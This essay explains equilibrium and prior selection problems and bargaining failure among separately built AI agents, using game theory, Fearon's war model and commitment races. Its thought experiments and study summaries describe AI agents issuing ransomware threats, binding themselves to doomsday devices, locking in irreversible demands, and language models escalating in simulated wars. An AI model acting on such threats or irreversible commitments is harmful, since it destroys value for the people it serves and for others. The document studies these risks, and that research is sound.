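# Equilibrium selection, prior selection and bargaining failure among AI systems

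## Background: AI agents as moves in a game between their principals

Equilibrium selection and prior selection are two problems that arise in bargaining between AI agents when different people or organisations build the agents separately. Even if each agent is competent and pursues exactly what its owner wants, the agents can fail to reach a deal that every side would have preferred. They may aim at different deals, which is the equilibrium selection problem, or start from different beliefs about each other, which is the prior selection problem. The research began with worries about *multipolar scenarios*, futures in which several powerful AI systems exist, none dominates, and a failed negotiation could end in destructive conflict. The same logic applies to much smaller negotiations, where it is easier to see.

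*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes two companies that each train a negotiating system and deploy it without consulting the other. Suppose one company makes batteries and the other makes cars. A battery costs $60 to make and is worth $100 to the carmaker, so any price in between leaves both companies better off than no sale. The battery company trained its agent on simulated sales that closed at $90, while the carmaker trained its agent on simulated purchases that closed at $70. When the agents meet, the seller's holds out for $90, the buyer's holds out for $70, and they reach no deal. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators at scale on supplier deals with binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

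### The vocabulary of games

A *principal* is the person, company or state on whose behalf an agent acts. Here the principals are the two companies. A *game* is a formal description of an interaction that specifies the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff under every combination of actions. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. In the battery case it can be profit, so a sale at $70 gives the seller 10 and the buyer 30. To keep the game small, we assume that each agent names one of two prices and that the sale goes through only if both name the same one. Each cell below gives the seller's payoff first.

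| | Buyer's agent names $70 | Buyer's agent names $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent names $70 | 10, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Seller's agent names $90 | 0, 0 | 30, 10 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The game in the table has two equilibria in which the agents always agree, one at $70 and one at $90. The seller would prefer $90, but if the buyer's agent is going to name $70, switching to $90 would reduce the seller's profit from 10 to zero. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks at random and names its own favourite price three times out of four. The prices then match in only three encounters out of eight, and each company earns 7.5 on average. Both companies would earn more from either deal, even though neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

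Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, make the related point that a game can have many Nash equilibria, and that stability alone does not make any one of them the right one to play. Equilibrium selection is a problem when the players have something to gain from each other. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so it hardly matters which one each player has in mind.

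An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. A sale at either $70 or $90 is Pareto-efficient, but failing to agree on a sale is not. The *disagreement outcome* is what the parties get if talks fail, which here is zero for each. For more complicated settings, where it has to be estimated, Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, suggests using either the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does, or the value it would expect if the agents learned independently.

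Stastny and colleagues define a *bargaining problem* as a game with several Pareto-efficient equilibria over which the principals' preferences conflict. The battery game is one. If both companies cared only about naming the same price, they would face what the paper calls a pure coordination problem, and a single message could settle it. In the actual game, a message such as "let's both say $90" is also an attempt to take the larger share.

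### Private information and priors

So far each agent has known everything about the other's situation. *Private information* is what one party knows and the other does not, and game theorists represent it as a player's *type*. Suppose the battery costs the seller either $60 or $80, and only the seller's agent knows which. The seller then has two possible types. A *prior* is the probability an agent assigns before it sees the evidence. For example, the buyer's agent might put 50% on the low-cost type. A *common prior* is one that all players share and know that they share. Here, that would mean both agents start from 50% and each knows that the other does.

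Once types enter, a strategy is a plan that lists what the player would do for each type it might turn out to have. The standard solution for such games is the *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, which Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, writes as a condition on every player $i$ and every type $\tau_i$ that the player might have:

$$\sum_{\tau_{-i}} V_i\{s_i(\tau_i), s_{-i}(\tau_{-i})\}\,P(\tau_{-i}\mid\tau_i)\;\ge\;\sup_{s_i'}\sum_{\tau_{-i}} V_i\{s_i', s_{-i}(\tau_{-i})\}\,P(\tau_{-i}\mid\tau_i)$$

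Here $s_i$ is the player's plan, $V_i$ its expected payoff, and $P$ the common prior; the subscript $-i$ means "everyone except $i$". The left side is the player's average payoff from following its plan, weighting the others' possible types by their probability. The right side is the best average payoff it could get from any other choice while the others keep to their plans. Whatever its type, and given what the prior implies about the others, a player cannot expect to do better by departing from its plan.

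A variant of the battery game illustrates the condition. The buyer's agent makes a single offer, $70 or $90, which the seller's agent accepts if it covers the cost. With a prior of 50% on the low-cost type, an offer of $70 earns the buyer $30 half the time, or $15 on average, while an offer of $90 always succeeds and earns $10. The buyer's agent therefore offers $70, which a low-cost seller accepts and a high-cost seller refuses. Neither side can gain by changing its plan, so this is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which private information alone sometimes prevents a sale. With a prior of 25%, an offer of $70 earns only $7.50 on average, so the buyer's agent offers $90 instead.

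If the agents have no common prior, the buyer's agent might hold a prior of 25% while the seller's agent believes it holds 50%. A high-cost seller then expects an offer of $70, which is too low to be worth accepting, so it doesn't negotiate. If it had, the buyer's agent would have offered $90 and each company would have earned $10. Both 25% and 50% could be reasonable estimates, but the companies lost the sale because the seller's agent was wrong about the other agent's prior.

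Economists usually rule this out by assumption. As Brafman and Tennenholtz observe, the typical approach assumes a probability distribution over the possible games that is common knowledge among the players. Each agent can then work out the other's beliefs from its own prior and the other's type, which avoids a long chain of guesses about guesses. This assumption is much less natural for two machines from different companies that have never exchanged information.

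### The learning game

Clifton's 2020 post models a game between the principals who build the agents, rather than between the agents themselves. In this *learning game*, each principal chooses a learning algorithm, and all of them deploy simultaneously. A learning algorithm, written $\sigma_i$, is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns its next action, so it determines both how the agent behaves at first and how experience changes that behavior. After deployment, the principals make no further moves, and the agents act for them from then on. Each principal has a reward function $r_i$, which scores states of the world by how much that principal values them. Its payoff $V_i(\sigma)$ is its expected long-run reward when all the algorithms $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n)$ are running.

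A *learning equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. For every principal $i$,

$$V_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sup_{\sigma_i'} V_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}),$$

which means that no principal could have earned more by shipping a different algorithm, given what the others shipped.

*Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) distinguishes two games. The agents play the *base game*, such as naming prices for batteries. The companies play the *learning game* months earlier, when they decide how to train their agents. An agent can look good in the base game and still be a poor choice in the learning game. Suppose both companies deploy flexible agents that adjust to each other and settle at $70, which is a Nash equilibrium of the base game. The battery company could instead have deployed an agent that never budges from $90, and the carmaker's flexible agent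 would have learned to pay it. The flexible agents' learning algorithms were therefore not a learning equilibrium. This is why Clifton and Riché do not accept convergence to a base-game equilibrium as a sufficient standard. They also do not accept good performance against a fixed list of opponents, since the other principals choose strategically too.

Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced the concept before Clifton's post, as a criticism of how researchers had borrowed from economics. Economists who study how people learn to play games can assume that everyone uses the same learning rule, because people are all built alike. Artificial agents come from different designers, who have no reason to use the same rule, so choosing an algorithm is itself a move in a game between the designers. Brafman and Tennenholtz also proved that learning equilibria with good payoffs exist for repeated games in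 which each player sees the other's past actions and payoffs. In their construction, the two agents try every pair of actions to discover the payoffs, then compute a Nash equilibrium and play it, and each punishes the other for departing from this scheme. When players cannot see each other's payoffs, such an equilibrium may not exist.

The scheme in this kind of existence proof works because both designers install matching parts of one procedure, including the same way of picking an equilibrium when the game has several. Designers who have never communicated can't be sure their procedures will match.

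### Two guarantees and what blocks them

Clifton would like to guarantee two things about the agents that principals deploy. First, the results are optimal according to some suitable *welfare function*, a rule that scores outcomes for all parties together based on considerations such as total benefit and fairness. Second, no principal has an incentive to deploy a differently designed agent, given what the others deploy. The first condition gives every principal a reason to join, and the second makes the arrangement self-enforcing. He also lists weaker versions that he considers more realistic, in which the agents satisfy both conditions only according to their own models of the world, or only in encounters where the stakes are high enough.

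The learning game has many equilibria, so the principals face an *equilibrium selection problem*. Agreeing on a welfare function does not solve it, because many different collections of agents may maximise the same function. If two principals deploy agents from different equilibria, they can do arbitrarily badly. Repeated games have an enormous number of equilibria because threats of punishment can sustain many different arrangements.

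The *prior selection problem* arises when agents have private information. Bayesian Nash equilibrium then requires a common prior, and Clifton sees no reason to expect one among agents from different principals unless the principals arrange it. He argues that evidence is compatible with many different beliefs, especially for an agent whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. More observation may not make the agents' beliefs converge either. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* discusses cases where the available data cannot show which of several models of another agent is right. For example, a bluffer and a sincere negotiator can say the same things until someone calls the bluff.

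Developers are already making choices of this sort. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, describes work at the AI company Anthropic on "negotiation norms" for agents that face other agents with conflicting goals. Anthropic is studying how wary an agent should be of an AI counterpart, and wants some scepticism without constant suspicion. By setting that level, Anthropic will in effect choose part of the agent's prior, and other developers may choose differently.

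A commenter on *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* objected that the formal apparatus adds little. The commenter argued that equilibrium selection and prior selection are both special cases of not knowing who your partner is, and that talking about equilibria and priors encourages solutions that work only for perfectly rational agents. This classification seems right, but separating the two problems is still useful because their remedies differ. For example, two companies could agree on a fair price rule and still disagree about how likely the other side is to be bluffing. Clifton replied that principals, unlike strangers who meet by chance, can coordinate in advance on what their agents will know about each other.

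The two problems grew out of work in 2019 and 2020 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to reduce risks of suffering on an astronomical scale and regards threats and conflict between powerful AI systems as a major source of those risks. Its research agenda, written by Clifton, was first published as the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda. An early form of the prior selection problem appears in the agenda's review of models of bargaining before a war, in which a peaceful settlement depends on both sides sharing a prior over military strength and an estimate of who would win. Clifton noted that if the sides disagree about those numbers, it is unclear how bargaining would proceed, and bargaining over the numbers could lead to a regress of further bargaining problems. The post that named both problems followed in April 2020.

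### Why testing one agent is not enough

In the learning game, Clifton assumes that $r_i$ perfectly captures what principal $i$ values. This is a large idealisation, and real agents fall well short of it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings for 69 employees and closed 186 deals without human intervention. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. A stronger model got $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12, and the people with weaker agents did not notice the disadvantage. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books after a five-minute chat with each participant. The agents' rankings of the books agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the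 people they served.

In those cases the agent serves its principal badly, and a more capable or better-informed agent could do better. Clifton's assumption sets these failures aside to separate *alignment*, getting an agent to pursue what its principal wants, from coordination between agents. Both selection problems remain, even though the battery company's agent and the carmaker's agent each do exactly what their principal asked.

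A developer therefore cannot establish how its agent will behave by examining that agent alone. The seller's agent in the opening case would pass any solo test, because it never sells below cost and closes every simulated sale. The trouble arises when it is paired with another agent. PYMNTS reports an example from a competition, run by researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One entrant had instructions that nothing mattered except winning, and opposing agents routinely walked away from it.

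Machine learning researchers call it *self-play* when an agent meets a copy of itself or a partner that trained alongside it, and *cross-play* when it meets an agent from a separate training run. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that self-play often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents that trained together. In the experiments in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), agents trained with a method called SAD coordinated well with their own training partners but failed with every other SAD agent, although their training runs differed only in the random seed. A change to the training objective raised the cross-play scores significantly. The agents in those experiments shared a single score, so their failures came from mismatched conventions rather than a conflict of interest.

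Clifton applies the same reasoning to two teams that each train a population of agents to be "fair" until the agents' behaviour is stable. The populations will probably settle into different equilibria, and the result could be disastrous when agents from the two populations meet. Earlier work on cooperation between AI systems and people blamed such breakdowns on human error, on the ground that people do not play equilibrium strategies. Clifton argues that cooperation can also break down between two flawless players if each plays its part in a different equilibrium.

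## What bargaining failure is and why capable agents might not avoid it

A *bargaining failure* is an outcome that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. The lost battery sale is a small example, and a war can be a very large one. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states would end up with such an outcome. War destroys things both sides value, and both know this before they start. They could agree in advance to whatever result they expect from fighting and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

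Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to go to war with a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, and any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better. To put this generally, let the prize be worth 1, let state A win a war with probability $p$, and let the war cost the two states $c_A$ and $c_B$. State A prefers peace if its share $x$ is larger than $p - c_A$, and state B prefers peace if $x$ is smaller than $p + c_B$. The agreements that both prefer to war form the *bargaining range*:

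$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

The range is $c_A + c_B$ wide, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. If A becomes stronger, the range moves in A's favour but gets no narrower. Showing that the attacker expected to gain more than it would lose is therefore not enough to explain a war, because a deal could have given it the same gain without fighting. The result rests on Fearon's assumptions that there is one true probability of victory, that neither state likes gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide the prize as finely as they like.

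This standard applies in hindsight. After the war, the winner has $80 and the loser has lost $20, and both would have been better off if the loser had handed over the $100. The standard does not measure how bad a failure is. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* reserves the term "bargaining failure" for cases in which each actor ends up much worse off than under a negotiated agreement. Its example is a Cold War-like standoff between AI systems that ends in nuclear war or something worse.

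### Causes of conflict between rational agents

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton applies Fearon's analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. He assumes each agent maximises its expected utility and argues that, apart from a few implausible edge cases, only three things can then lead to an outcome they all regret.

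One cause of bargaining failure is private information that its owner does not disclose. A country may attack because it thinks its rival will probably give in without much of a fight, and then find that it was wrong. Talking beforehand does not necessarily help, as Fearon pointed out, because a weak state also has a reason to call itself strong. Proof can work better. In the earlier battery example, the seller's cost is either $60 or $80. A high-cost seller could open its books to show that it can't accept $70, and the buyer's agent would then offer $90. The buyer's agent could then infer that a seller that keeps its books closed has low costs. Economists call this process *unravelling*. The parties with the most to gain from disclosure go first, and others can then draw conclusions about those who stay silent.

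Conflict can also arise because the parties can't commit to a peaceful settlement. A country that expects its neighbour to overtake it may attack now, even if the neighbour sincerely promises restraint, because nothing will hold the neighbour to that promise once it is strong. Fearon stressed that the shift in power does not explain the attack by itself, because if the rising country could bind itself, it could offer concessions now and later that would leave both better off than war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that such commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

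Fearon also considered whether wars happen because some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided, but he found this explanation less convincing. The parties can usually add side payments or draw lots, and he notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, and a state that has just lost a holy site on a coin toss may prefer to fight for it. Powell (2006) concluded that indivisibility is really a commitment problem.

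The remaining cause, *miscoordination*, was not on Fearon's list because he assumed that states would find an efficient equilibrium whenever one existed. Clifton drops that assumption. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both think the other will probably swerve, both drive straight on and crash. *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents* (DiGiovanni and Clifton) counts both bargaining problems, such as Chicken, and pure coordination failures as miscoordination. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "miscoordination" mainly for failures between agents with the same goal, and "conflict" for other failures.

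*Conflict-prone preferences* make all of these problems worse because they shrink the range of agreements that the parties prefer to fighting. Suppose each state in Fearon's example is spiteful and counts every dollar the other receives as a 50-cent loss to itself. War is now worth $30 − $15 = $15 to each, and a state will fight rather than accept less than about $43. The bargaining range, previously $30 to $70, shrinks to about $43 to $57. If each state counted the other's dollar as a full dollar lost, no range would be left. Clifton considers such extremes unlikely, but milder versions could arise by accident. For example, if developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can do well by giving up some of its own score to lower everyone else's. An AI that learns from human behaviour could also pick up biases that those humans would disown.

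### Conflict in and out of equilibrium

Clifton divides the causes of conflict by whether the conflict could happen in a Nash equilibrium, or in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if there is private information. In either equilibrium, agents predict each other's strategies correctly. He also lists two other causes that he considers implausible.

| Cause | Example | Possible in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
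| Private information | A country attacks a rival that turns out to be strong | Yes |
| Inability to commit | A country attacks a neighbour before it can grow | Yes |
| Indivisible prize, with no way to draw lots | Two princes claim one throne | Yes |
| A poor equilibrium, although a better one exists | Two hunters each chase a hare when together they could catch a stag | Yes |
| Miscoordination | Both drivers in Chicken go straight on | No |
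| Fear of agents that punish cooperation | An agent refuses all deals because it suspects that the other side attacks dealmakers | No |

The equilibrium selection problem, as in the original battery case, falls under miscoordination.

The prior selection problem is not on the list, and it seems to include both failures that can happen in equilibrium and failures that can't. The high-cost battery seller that did not negotiate was wrong about the buyer's strategy, so that failure could not have happened in equilibrium. But two agents can also predict exactly what the other will do and still fight, because they disagree about the facts. If both states in Fearon's example are certain that they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much.

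Fearon did not accept this last case as a fully rational explanation of war. Following the economist John Harsanyi, he held that rational agents with the same information must arrive at the same probabilities, so any disagreement must come from private information or imperfect reasoning. The prior selection problem arises if rational agents can have the same information and still assign different probabilities.

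### What failure among AI systems could look like

The mildest failures would resemble ordinary business disputes. An AI buyer and an AI seller might deadlock, or two legal agents might go to trial over a case that both clients would have preferred to settle. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists some less familiar things that AI systems might bargain over, including the allocation of computing power, compensation for the AIs' own labour, and the written specification of a successor that they train together.

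Threats can make a bargaining failure much worse. Suppose an agent encrypts a company's records and binds itself to delete them unless the company pays, while the company's agent has bound itself never to pay. The attacker deletes the records and earns nothing, and the company loses its data, which neither side wanted. The attacker made the threat only because it thought the company might pay, and by the time it learned otherwise it could not back down.

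In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more extreme example. Two agents are negotiating over which values to instil in a superintelligent successor, and each submits a program to bargain on its behalf. One program demands a 50% share no matter what. The other demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if refused. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. Both agents would have preferred a deal, or even an ordinary struggle for power without the device.

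The same agenda describes a case without a doomsday device. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can build a successor that will accept nothing less than 60% of it. When one AI locks in this demand, the other can verify it only after a delay. Both lock in 60%, and each discovers too late that the other has done the same. These are *incompatible commitments*, binding demands that cannot all be met.

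### Commitment races

Neither AI has to be foolish for this to happen. Suppose that an even split gives each AI 50, that conflict leaves both with nothing, and that an AI which holds back will settle for 40 if it finds that the other has already locked in 60. Let $q$ be the probability that an AI assigns to the other locking in. Its average payoffs are

$$\text{lock in: } 60(1-q), \qquad \text{hold back: } 50(1-q) + 40q.$$

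Locking in is better whenever $q$ is below 20%. If both AIs put $q$ at 5%, both lock in and get nothing. A more destructive conflict would lower the threshold, but not always by enough to prevent this. If each AI would lose 100 in a conflict, the threshold falls to about 7%, so two AIs that put $q$ at 5% would still lock in.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes the general pattern. An agent that cares only about future consequences will give in to a demand once it learns that the other side can't withdraw it. Each agent therefore gains by committing before the other does, which leads to a *commitment race*. All of them would benefit from learning more about the world and each other before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows too little. An agent moves "first" in this race if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, regardless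 of which commits earlier in clock time.

An agent could defend against this by refusing to learn what others have committed to. DiGiovanni describes an agent, Alice, that wants to follow a sophisticated bargaining strategy but can't yet prove to others that she will. In the meantime, Bob might lock in a high demand in the hope that she will adapt to it. Alice can remove his incentive by making sure she can't learn of his demand. But Bob can do the same, and then each commits without knowing what the other has committed to.

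Making the demand conditional does not necessarily help either. Each AI could commit to demanding 60% unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, an AI might expect others to exploit this exception by demanding more, and so it may keep its demand unconditional.

Bargaining can fail even when neither side is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different formulas for a fair split, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

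### The argument that capable AIs would not fight

There are serious reasons to think that sufficiently advanced AIs would avoid most of these outcomes. People are bad at proving their intentions to each other, but software might be very good at it. An AI could give its counterpart a copy of itself to examine. Two AIs could also guarantee a treaty by building a joint successor whose goal is to carry it out, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". If these methods work, agents can reveal their strength and keep their promises, which removes two reasons for fighting.

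Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that such transparency can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose instead that the players submit computer programs that can read each other's source code, and that both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would defect against it.

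*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this approach to private information. In its main example, one country offers to divide some territory with another whose army may be weak or strong. If the first country thinks its rival is probably weak, it makes a low offer, which a strong rival rejects, and they go to war. The rival could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. Unravelling fails because the strong country would rather fight than reveal that weak point.

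DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a device that makes both disclosure and cooperation conditional. It reveals its owner's private information and carries out an agreed plan only if the other side's device will do the same. Against any other device, it reveals nothing and punishes. They prove that an outcome can be an equilibrium of this game if it is feasible and gives every player $j$, whatever its type $t_j$, an expected payoff $x_j$ that satisfies

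$$x_j(t_j)\;\ge\;\max_{a_j}\;\mathbb{E}_{t_{-j}\sim q(\cdot\mid t_j)}\;u_j\big(t,(a_j,\tau_{-j}(\cdot\mid t_{-j}))\big).$$

Here $u_j$ is the player's payoff, $a_j$ is an action it might take, $\tau_{-j}$ is the harshest punishment the others can impose, and $q$ is the common prior over types. The right side is the most a player can expect if it departs from the plan and is punished, without knowing the others' types. Since the plan gives it at least as much, it has no reason to depart. Efficient outcomes are always among these equilibria, so in principle two such agents never have to fight over private information.

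They also show how to build the device as a program that works even if its counterpart is not an exact copy. The program simulates its counterpart to see whether it would disclose and cooperate. Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, so with a small probability $\varepsilon$ each cooperates without checking, which eventually stops the loop. This makes the program slightly exploitable. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. To protect their secrets, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box where the copies inspect each other's code. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

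The theorem assumes that the two selection problems have already been solved. The players have a common prior $q$, and their devices aim at the same plan. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge the second problem, noting that a game may have several efficient and arguably fair plans and that agents still have to coordinate on one.

### Replies to the optimists

Several replies concern timing. Becoming transparent may be slow and difficult, and an AI that spends months designing a successor that others can inspect could fall behind a rival that doesn't. Clifton thinks this pressure would be strongest early on, when several developers are racing. An early system might also be able to start a destructive conflict well before it can redesign itself or understand another system's code. Until then, it would be little better than people at proving its intentions.

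Other obstacles might never go away. Finding out how willing a very complex system is to fight may require resource-intensive simulations of what it would do in many situations, and it may be hard to verify that the information it discloses is the information it actually uses. In practice, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out, AIs whose developers have not coordinated might also be unable to read each other's commitments, because these may be implicit in the neural networks' parameters.

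Credible commitment also makes threats more effective. Hammond and colleagues observe that ransomware becomes more profitable if the attacker can guarantee that payment will restore the data. Clifton adds that perfect credibility and perfect disclosure might eliminate conflict over private information and broken promises. But a moderate improvement in credibility could be worse than none, because it could encourage agents to commit to more threats, some of which they would then have to carry out. He cites unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk that suggests the same.

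The reply most relevant to equilibrium selection is that agents can make incompatible commitments even when those commitments are perfectly credible. Agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to, and proving a commitment afterwards is too late. In a 2026 model, DiGiovanni grants the optimists fully credible commitments and no private information, but the agents can still lock in demands of 50% and 70% and end up in conflict. The model does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, and DiGiovanni considers dropping that assumption one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining.

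*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) answers this reply by arguing that a superintelligence has no need to hurry, because its only real deadline is the moment when it looks at the other side's commitment. Before then, it can think for as long as it likes, choose a demand close to half, and adopt a punishment that grows with the overlap between the demands. The proposed rule leaves each side with 47% if both demand 51%, a small loss, but with only 20% if both demand 60%. The scheme therefore depends on the two sides guessing well.

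The author then found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent can benefit from adding an exception to its commitment, under which it gives in to anyone who locked in a demand without knowing about the exception. The agent does better by yielding to such opponents, and the exception doesn't encourage anyone to lock in a demand, since it excludes those who knew about it. But if many agents add the exception, locking in a demand becomes advantageous, and the race may start again. The author now claims only that the scheme would stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

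The optimists seem to be right that, given enough time and ability, AIs should be able to avoid many conflicts that arise from secrecy or broken promises, which are a large part of the problem. Their argument is much weaker for the first generation of capable systems, and weaker still for miscoordination, where each agent's best choice depends on a guess about the other's. Some methods can limit the damage from incompatible commitments, including *safe Pareto improvements*, which change how agents bargain in a way that leaves nobody worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on these methods, expects advanced AIs to adopt them by default, but worries that hasty early commitments could make them impossible to use.

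### Which failures researchers have observed

Experiments have produced the milder failures. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has long since replaced, on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Both models had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, so this was a pure coordination failure.

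Results are harder to interpret when agents have mixed motives. Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark called GovSim, in which groups of agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. When one agent took too much, the others often responded by taking more. All the agents ended up worse off, which fits the definition of a bargaining failure. But these models date from 2024 or earlier and may simply have failed to foresee the consequences. In another experiment, language models controlled eight simulated nations, and all five models tested escalated in some way even though peaceful options were available. Nothing was at stake in these simulations, so they are better evidence of a tendency in the models than of how likely a war is.

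DiGiovanni and Clifton cite direct evidence from a 2017 negotiation experiment. An agent trained to bargain through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, failed to reach a deal with people more often than an agent that imitated human negotiators. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices for a biology textbook until both prices were about $24 million. Each seller's pricing rule may have seemed sensible on its own, though the episode was harmless and involved no bargaining in the usual sense.

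The closest historical parallels to a machine that can't back down come from the military. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, an automated system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. Perimeter shows that a state will automate a threat to make it credible, and the 2003 shootdown shows that human supervision may not stop a mistake.

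The severe failures among AI systems described above, such as the successors that each demand 60%, come from thought experiments. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents that can make binding commitments were not yet widespread, and DiGiovanni and Clifton note that their devices require more transparency than current AI systems have. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models already endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, first in conversations and then in negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents.

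## Why several cooperative outcomes can each be stable

Miscoordination is possible because a game can have several equilibria, each of which is stable on its own. Suppose a two-player game has the equilibria $s = (s_1, s_2)$ and $s' = (s_1', s_2')$. If player 1 aims at $s$ and player 2 aims at $s'$, they end up playing $(s_1, s_2')$, which may not be an equilibrium at all. The game has an *equilibrium selection problem* if the players choose independently and some mixture of this kind leaves both worse off than either equilibrium would have:

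$$V_i(s_1, s_2') < \min\{V_i(s),\, V_i(s')\} \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2.$$

In the battery game, each company earns at least 10 from either deal, but nothing if the seller's agent names $90 and the buyer's agent names $70.

In pure coordination, such as two oncoming drivers choosing a side of the road, any rule works if both players know it. In a bargaining problem, each player prefers a different equilibrium. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an additional difficulty. Any rule for choosing between $70 and $90 favours one of the companies.

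### Three ways to share the road

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton uses a lopsided version of Chicken that two players repeat indefinitely. When only player 1 yields, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2. When only player 2 yields, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1. If neither yields, they crash, which is worse for each than yielding. For simplicity, assume the players gain nothing extra when both yield, so the efficient outcomes are those in which exactly one player yields in every round.

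The players could simply take turns. Player 1 then averages (−1.5 + 5)/2 = 1.75 and player 2 averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Player 2 might object that this is unfair and propose equal payoffs instead. For that, player 1 has to yield in twelve rounds for every seven in which player 2 yields:

$$\frac{12(-1.5) + 7(5)}{19} = \frac{12(2) + 7(-1)}{19} = \frac{17}{19} \approx 0.89.$$

Clifton adds that player 2 might demand even more, because it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it. If player 2 never yields, player 1 does best by yielding every time, which gets it −1.5, whereas player 2 can still get −1 if player 1 never yields. One way to turn this advantage into a rule is to equalize the players' gains over these two payoffs. Player 1 then yields in 13 of 19 rounds, and each player gains about 2.05.

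| Rule | How often player 1 yields | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1 round in 2 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Equal payoffs | 12 rounds in 19 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Equal gains from the low point | 13 rounds in 19 | 0.55 | 1.05 |

All of these outcomes are efficient, and a reasonable person could defend any of them as fair.

### How punishment keeps each pattern stable

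The *folk theorems* are results about repeated games. Suppose a sequence of moves gives each player an average payoff at least as high as that player can guarantee itself alone. According to these theorems, if the players care enough about the future, some Nash equilibrium produces those same payoffs. Clifton and Riché summarise how to construct such an equilibrium: choose the target payoffs and strategies that achieve them, then add a punishment for any player who departs from those strategies.

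In Chicken, a player can punish by driving straight on for a long run of rounds. Suppose the players are taking turns yielding and player 1 refuses when its turn comes. The crash hurts player 1 immediately, but player 1 may hope that player 2 will back down and accept a worse pattern for itself. If player 2 instead drives straight on for the next 20 rounds, player 1 can get no more than −1.5 in each of them, compared with its usual average of 1.75. Player 2 can easily sustain this punishment because it gets 2 whenever player 1 yields. If player 2 refuses to yield, player 1 can push it down from 0.5 to −1 in the same way.

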